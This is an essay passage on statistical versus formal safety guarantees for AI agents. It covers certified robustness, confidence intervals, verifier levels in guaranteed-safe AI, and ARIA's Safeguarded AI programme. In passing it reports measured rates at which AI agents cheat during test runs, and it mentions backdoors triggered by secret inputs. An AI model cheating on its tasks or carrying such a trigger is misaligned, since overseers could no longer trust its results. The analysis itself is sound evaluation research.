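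Let *p* be the probability of that most likely class. Cohen and colleagues prove that if *p* is above ½, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by its full range or 100 pixels by a tenth of that range each.

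Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the leading class cannot lose much of its probability. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier that would lose the most divides the images along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, a shift of size *r* only reduces the leading class's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as *r* is less than R.

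So far this is a proof that covers every change up to size R and assumes nothing about the network. But the formula depends on *p*, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then 100,000 more to get a lower limit on *p* at 99.9% confidence, and puts that limit into the formula. If 98,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same class, the limit is about 0.9786, and with σ = 0.25 the certified distance is about 0.51.

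Cohen and colleagues write that one can verify the smoothed classifier's robustness "simply by estimating the probabilities". They also correctly state that this leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the program returns a distance that is too large. Sampling also limits what the program can certify. If a network gave every image the same class, no change to an image, however large, could alter the answer. But from 100,000 identical answers the program can conclude only that *p* is at least 0.99993, so it certifies a distance of just 3.8σ.

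The 0.1% error limit applies to each image tested, not to each certificate issued. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5. About 245 of the images were classified correctly and certified to a distance of 0.5, and the expected error could be as high as 0.2% of those certificates. On a set of images where the classifier is hardly ever robust, the program would issue few certificates, and most of them could be wrong.

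### What 95% confidence doesn't mean

Before the runs, the procedure for computing a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of producing one that contains the true value. Once the runs are finished, the interval has fixed ends, and the true value is either between them or not. People often mistake the 95% for the probability that the true value lies inside the finished interval.

We know that the message-sending agent's true probability of sending a bad message is 1/901, or about 0.00111. Suppose a tester happens to see only 4 bad messages in 10,000 runs. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is then 0.00011 to 0.00102, which doesn't contain 1/901, so the true value can't have a 95% probability of lying in that interval.

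Even careful writers use wording that encourages the misreading. PRISM's manual says that the actual value should "fall into" the interval the stated percentage of the time, as if the value varied and the interval were fixed. For the network that always gives the same class, Cohen and colleagues write that after *n* identical answers, *p* exceeds its lower limit "with probability" at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted chance of error. But *p* is 1 here, so it is certain to exceed the limit. Their formal theorem about the program doesn't make this mistake.

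A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that people want, but it also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. The analysis multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate by the probability that an agent with that rate would produce the observed runs, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

The 1,497 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.002, but they don't by themselves determine the probability that the rate is that low.

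| What we believed before the test | Probability, after the test, that the rate is at most 0.002 |
|---|---|
| All failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 95% |
| 90% of such agents fail at a rate of 0.003, and 10% at 0.001 | 69% |
| 99% of such agents fail at a rate of 0.003, and 1% at 0.001 | 17% |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.001 is about 20 times as likely to pass this test as one with a rate of 0.003. Passing is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, but if 99 agents in 100 have the higher rate, most of those that pass will still have it. The first row matches the confidence level almost exactly, which may be one reason people still make this mistake. But it is strange to treat all rates as equally likely for an agent designed to work, since that implies a 50% chance that the agent fails in more than half of its runs.

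The prior might come from the track record of similar agents, if they have one. A 95% Bayesian interval then contains the true failure rate 95% of the time, on average over agents drawn from that prior. For a particular failure rate, it may do so less often, so it need not be sound in Budde and colleagues' sense.

### Stating a claim in five parts

Comparing the methods requires some common form for their results. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006) introduced a framework in which one can compare the correctness guarantees of sampling and numerical algorithms. For a safety claim about a particular system, five pieces of information remove most of the ambiguity:

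1. the system or model that the claim is about
2. the property
3. the bound
4. the chance that the bound is wrong
5. the assumptions

The two reports of 0.0011 for the message-sending agent then look quite different. The calculated claim is that the probability of ever sending a bad message in the five-row table is 1/901. This figure has no sampling error, but it assumes that the table's probabilities are right and that each draft is independent of the last. The sampled claim is that the probability for the real agent is between 0.00055 and 0.00197. The procedure behind this range misses the true value at most 5% of the time, assuming that the test requests were drawn at random from the requests the agent will receive.

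Three published figures have the same form. The first is Cohen and colleagues' result for ImageNet. The second is Spieker and colleagues' PRISM result for the small language model that plans manufacturing steps, when trained on 15% of the data. The third is the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

| | Image classifier | Manufacturing plans | Cheating agent |
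|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 49% | 0 | 0.8% |
| System or model | A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 | A Markov chain extracted from the language model | GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's test environments |
| Property | The class is right, and no change smaller than 0.5 alters it | The plan is in the wrong order | The agent cheats during the run |
| Bound | A certified distance for each image; the 49% is a share of 500 images | 0 for the chain; on average between 0 and 0.093 for the language model | None; 0.8% is an estimate |
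| Chance that the bound is wrong | At most 0.1% per image | None from sampling | Not given beside the figure |
| Main assumptions | The 500 images are typical | The model draws its tokens with the probabilities in the chain | The scenarios resemble real work, and the test detects cheating reliably |

The paper's abstract calls the image classifier's figure "certified" accuracy and omits the 0.1% and the number of images. The body calls it "approximate certified" accuracy and explains both. If the 500 images were drawn at random, a 95% interval for the share in the whole collection would run from about 44.5% to 53.5%, so the choice of images matters far more than the 0.1%.

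The abstract also doesn't mention that nobody can run the smoothed classifier exactly. In practice, a program classifies some noisy copies of the image and returns the most common class, or abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make it abstain much more often, even within the certified distance.

For the manufacturing plans, the figure of 0 describes the chain, which leaves out the discarded paths. Once those paths are allowed for, the figure for the language model could be anywhere from 0 to 0.093. This range is not a confidence interval, and solving the chain more precisely wouldn't narrow it.

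The cheating rate needs the most additional information. Gray Swan defines it as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and that the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which cannot be right, because one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

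If the average over 25 scenarios is 0.8%, the individual rates add up to about 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra might have cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the others, or rarely in several. In the first case, the relevant rate for a company whose work resembles that scenario would be 20%. The uncertainty also depends on the number of runs. One cheating run out of 125 would also give 0.8%, and if those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the rate measured for Claude Opus 5.5.

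The rate also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Both results can be correct, because the tasks differ and the definitions of cheating may too, but neither is the probability that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in general.

In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that even small cheating rates add up in everyday use, because agents have such chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. This calculation assumes that ordinary work offers the same kinds of temptation as the 25 scenarios. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

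## Whether a sampled bound counts as a safety guarantee

Researchers disagree about whether a sampled claim is a safety guarantee, even when a developer states all five of its parts. For the message-sending agent, these include a bound of 0.002 on its failure probability and a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, defines verification as providing "justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, which is broad enough to include such a claim. Wadhwa and colleagues write that estimates from sampling "offer no sound guarantees", although they use a sampled interval to extend their bounds from single prompts to a whole collection of prompts.

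The answer matters most for guaranteed-safe AI, an approach whose supporters want the developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees.

### What guaranteed-safe AI requires

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
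- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns an agent in a given world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the agent causes harm. The verifier computes or estimates this number and returns a range for it. The agent qualifies if every value in the range is permissible.

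The five-row table describes both the message-sending agent and its surroundings. The specification could require that the probability of ever sending a bad message be at most 0.002. The verifier could either solve the agent's equation or simulate the table 10,000 times.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some steps may be open choices. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as open choices, since they doubt anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The specification must then hold for everything the people in the model might do, which simulation alone can't establish.

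### Which level a sampled bound reaches

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states to look for failures.

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 6 | Estimates that converge on the right answer, with every possible input covered if the program runs forever |
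| 7 | The same, with the search directed towards likely failures |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A bound that the true failure probability never exceeds; a proof is the case where the bound is 0 |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider only levels 8, 9 and 10 strong guarantees.

Proofs and computed probabilities share level 9. The proof that the message-sending agent sends nothing unchecked gives a bound of 0, and the certificate for bad messages gives a bound of 0.0012. In both cases the true probability in the model cannot be higher. (Treating a proof as a bound of 0 works for claims that something never happens, but not for claims such as "the agent eventually stops".)

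A sampled bound does not meet the wording of level 9. An agent with a failure probability of 0.003 has about a 1% chance of completing 1,497 runs without a failure. Its developer would then report, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.002, which is false. A smaller δ makes false bounds rarer, but level 9 requires that they never occur.

It is less clear whether a sampled bound reaches level 8. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a formula for how much of the state space the verifier has covered, and a clean test record doesn't provide one. Nine in ten runs of the message-sending agent take the same path, so most runs cover nothing new. However, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, describes level 8 as estimation with "practical nonasymptotic convergence bounds". The Clopper-Pearson interval fits that description because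 it gives a valid margin for any number of runs.

The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI in the 2024 paper is even more permissive. It lets the verifier estimate the number, and a note allows it to use randomness. The definition doesn't limit how often a randomized verifier may be wrong, so even a bound with 50% confidence would technically qualify. To be useful, the definition would need a maximum value for δ.

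### A million clean miles

Dalrymple and colleagues also give an example of a quantitative assessment that uses only testing. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles.

A million test miles without a failure are only weak evidence that a car fails at most once per million miles. A car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, of completing the test without a failure, so a clean test supports the claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles, and lowering it to one would take three million miles without a failure.

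The calculation assumes that failures on different miles are independent. Suppose a tester gives the message-sending agent 30 different requests about 50 times each, and whether the agent fails depends only on the request. The 1,497 clean runs then contain only 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the 95% bound is 0.095 instead of 0.002.

A sampled bound also holds only if conditions stay the same as in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Deliberate attackers are a more serious problem because they look for the inputs that random tests miss. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In an extreme case, someone may have planted a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret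 trigger, which random tests would almost never include.

These objections apply more to tests of the real system than to sampling itself. When the runs are simulated from a world model, the main weakness is the world model, as it is for a proof.

### Accepting a small chance of error

A 5% chance of error is too high for a dangerous system, but testers can reduce δ to one in a billion with only about seven times as many clean runs. A false result is then more likely to come from a programming mistake than from bad luck. Tools that search for proofs can contain such mistakes too, as the wrong answers in the neural network competition show.

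Cryptographers already rely on random tests to find prime numbers for encryption keys. Each round of the Miller-Rabin test does a calculation on a large odd number using a second, randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes each round with probability at most ¼. The chance that a composite number passes 40 independent rounds is therefore at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴.

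The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good reason to reject random tests as a way of establishing truths, because they already accept long, complicated proofs that may also contain errors. Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that experts can convince themselves of a theorem just by studying an ordinary proof, but with a random test they must also trust that the tester chose the numbers at random.

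Readers of an AI developer's test report have to trust the developer, but Dalrymple suggested a partial remedy. A certificate could record every step of a randomised calculation, and a checker would confirm that its random numbers match those from a public source (a random beacon). If the beacon publishes the numbers only after the developer has fixed the agent and the test, the developer can't pick numbers that favour the agent. This works for simulations, which anyone can repeat from the same numbers, but not for tests in the real world.

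The comparison with prime numbers breaks down because an unsafe agent might fail on only one request in a billion. Every composite number fails at least three quarters of the possible rounds, so a few dozen rounds are enough to expose it. A smaller δ makes us more confident that an agent's failure rate is below some positive number, but it can never establish that the rate is zero.

Sampling can also support a guarantee that has no δ. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are clean and the next one fails is

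(1 − p)ⁿ × p.

An agent with a high failure rate *p* is unlikely to pass the test, and one with a low *p* is unlikely to fail afterwards. The probability that an agent completes *n* clean runs and then fails the next one is largest when *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), where it is about 0.37/(*n* + 1). For 1,497 runs this is 0.00025. A company that uses an agent once, and only if it has completed 1,497 clean runs, therefore has at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a failure, whatever the agent's true failure rate.

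This guarantee applies to the company's rule, not to an agent that has already passed. The message-sending agent has a 19% chance of passing, and if it does, its next run still fails with probability 1/901, or about 0.0011. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the company uses the agent more than once. For *m* later runs, the chance of a clean test followed by at least one failure is at most

m/(n + m) × (n/(n + m))^(n/m).

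| Later runs, compared with test runs | Highest chance of a clean test followed by a failure |
|---|---|
| A hundredth as many | 0.4% |
| A tenth as many | 3.5% |
| The same number | 25% |
| Ten times as many | 72% |

### Rare failures and heavy use

Suppose we want 95% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of failing even once in its next *m* runs. Its failure rate must then be at most about 0.01/*m*, and showing this takes about 300 × *m* test runs without a failure. An agent that will do 1,000 jobs needs 300,000 such runs. A chatbot that receives 2.5 billion messages a day would need about 300 years of traffic without a failure to support the same claim about one year of use.

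This makes sampling a poor basis for claims about catastrophic risks. Two 1993 papers made this point about safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered requirements such as at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a common standard for aircraft systems. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

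In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if we know nothing about a program's failure rate before testing, a program that passes a test without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. They also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar software, but found it too weak to establish ultrahigh dependability even when combined with testing.

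Testing a language model agent can be much cheaper than running test flights. If each run takes a minute, 10,000 copies of an agent can complete three billion runs in about seven months. A large developer could show this way that the failure rate is at most one in a billion per run. But if runs are cheap, customers will also use the agent far more, and the number of test runs needed grows in proportion to use. Sampled bounds are better suited to agents with limited use, or to failures that people can tolerate occasionally.

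Combining components is another way to reach low failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. If two independent checkers each miss at most one bad draft in 1,000, the pair would miss at most one in a million. Testing the checkers separately takes about 3,000 trials without a miss for each, compared with about three million for testing the pair directly.

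Butler and Finelli objected that one would also have to show that the failures are independent, which is as hard as measuring the joint failure rate directly. Suppose the second checker misses a tenth of the drafts that the first one misses, because the same drafts confuse both. Together they then miss one draft in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, even though each still meets its own limit. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models with similar training data may well share weaknesses too.

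### Testing until something passes

Developers often test many versions of an agent and release one that passes. Suppose all 20 candidates have a failure probability of 0.002 or slightly more, and each must complete 1,497 runs without a failure. Each candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer could then release an unsafe agent and truthfully report that it passed a test at 95% confidence. The same thing can happen if a developer tests one unsafe agent 20 times and reports only the best result.

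The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each one must pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. The chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Each candidate needs 2,993 clean runs instead of 1,497, only about twice as many.

A developer who doesn't know how many candidates there will be can give each new candidate half the previous one's share of δ. The first gets 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first candidate needs 1,843 clean runs, and each later one needs about 346 more than the one before.

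A developer can also choose a candidate with one set of runs and test it with a fresh set. The test needs no correction if it happens only once. If the candidate fails and the developer repairs it, testing the repaired version counts as another attempt.

Checking a single test repeatedly as the results come in creates a similar problem. Budde and colleagues describe a correction by Frey that sets a stricter confidence level in advance, so a tester can safely calculate an interval after every run. But the right level becomes very hard to find somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs, and a bound of 0.002 needs more runs than that, so Wald's sequential test is more practical.

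All these corrections depend on an honest count of the attempts. Someone who sees only one report of a passed test can't tell whether 19 failed tests came before it. A public register, in which developers announce each test before they start it, would help. A random beacon alone would not be enough, because a developer could still test another candidate with the next set of numbers.

A sound verifier that computes its bounds doesn't need a correction for repeated testing. If all 20 candidates exceed the limit in the model, it rejects all 20, however often the developer runs it. Choosing among many candidates can still favour one with faults that the model or specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that an approximate definition of harm may stop matching people's judgement once a system optimises for it.

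### The world model as the weak point

Some critics think the choice of verifier matters less than the quality of the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. He wrote that the threats that worry people most involve systems too complex to model and starting conditions too hard to measure.

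Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They rank world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. Engineers can write good models for aircraft controllers by hand, but they would probably need AI to model an economy or an ecosystem, and people would then have to check that model.

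Their main replies to the objection are these:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable.
- An AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, it should also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

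The point about uncertainty is right, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use, because an allowance for a small chance of model error at each step can easily exceed the failure probability the verifier calculated.

The argument from dangerous plans is less convincing. An AI system needs to understand the world well enough to make one harmful plan work, while a safety guarantee has to cover every harmful plan. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

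Every approach needs assumptions, and explicit ones are easier for regulators and other outsiders to challenge, but this doesn't show that a proof about a model is better evidence than a test of the real system. A real test relies on the system's surroundings staying the same, but it needs no account of how they work.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong. If the monitor finds any, a simpler backup takes over. They add that switching the system off is not always safe, for example if it is driving a car.

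### What ARIA's programme accepts

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to decide which kinds of evidence to fund. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with Dalrymple's 2024 plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple thought ordinary evaluations were inadequate for this, because a clean result is very weak evidence about prompts outside the test. The plan instead called for a probabilistic guarantee that covers an infinite range of starting conditions.

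At first the programme allowed several kinds of evidence. Dalrymple widened its machine-learning part to include levels 7 to 9, so it could have accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, as long as they involved a search for the worst case. The plan also included the certificates for randomised calculations, as an alternative if full proofs turned out to be too difficult.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and its planned £18 million award in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably appear without the programme's help. Dalrymple also said that training AI systems to write proofs gives them less opportunity to cheat, because a proof has to cover "all cases – not just test cases".

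The programme's current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still allows specifications that limit the probability of harm, but it no longer mentions certificates for randomised calculations. Its examples of evidence include proofs from automated solvers and reach-avoid supermartingales. A supermartingale is a function that assigns a number to each state so that the average over the possible next states is never higher than the current number. The certificate that bounds the message-sending agent's failure probability at 0.0012 works in this way. For systems with neural networks, an AI can search for a suitable function, and a much simpler program can check it.

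The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May call for proposals, asks for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. But in a 2025 benchmark, language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in one programming language and 27% in another.

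ARIA also requires testing to find mistakes that a proof can't reveal, such as an incomplete specification or a false assumption. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one week for independent attackers to try to break it, and one week to review the results. The attackers choose their methods instead of drawing them at random, so a week without a successful attack doesn't bound the failure probability.

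According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by December 2026 the programme had a budget of £59 million and was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

The objection about world models is weaker here than in most fields, because programs have exact rules and attackers can reach them only through certain inputs. The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit incorrect settings or tamper with the software supply chain, since proofs about code don't prevent them. By its estimate, the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.
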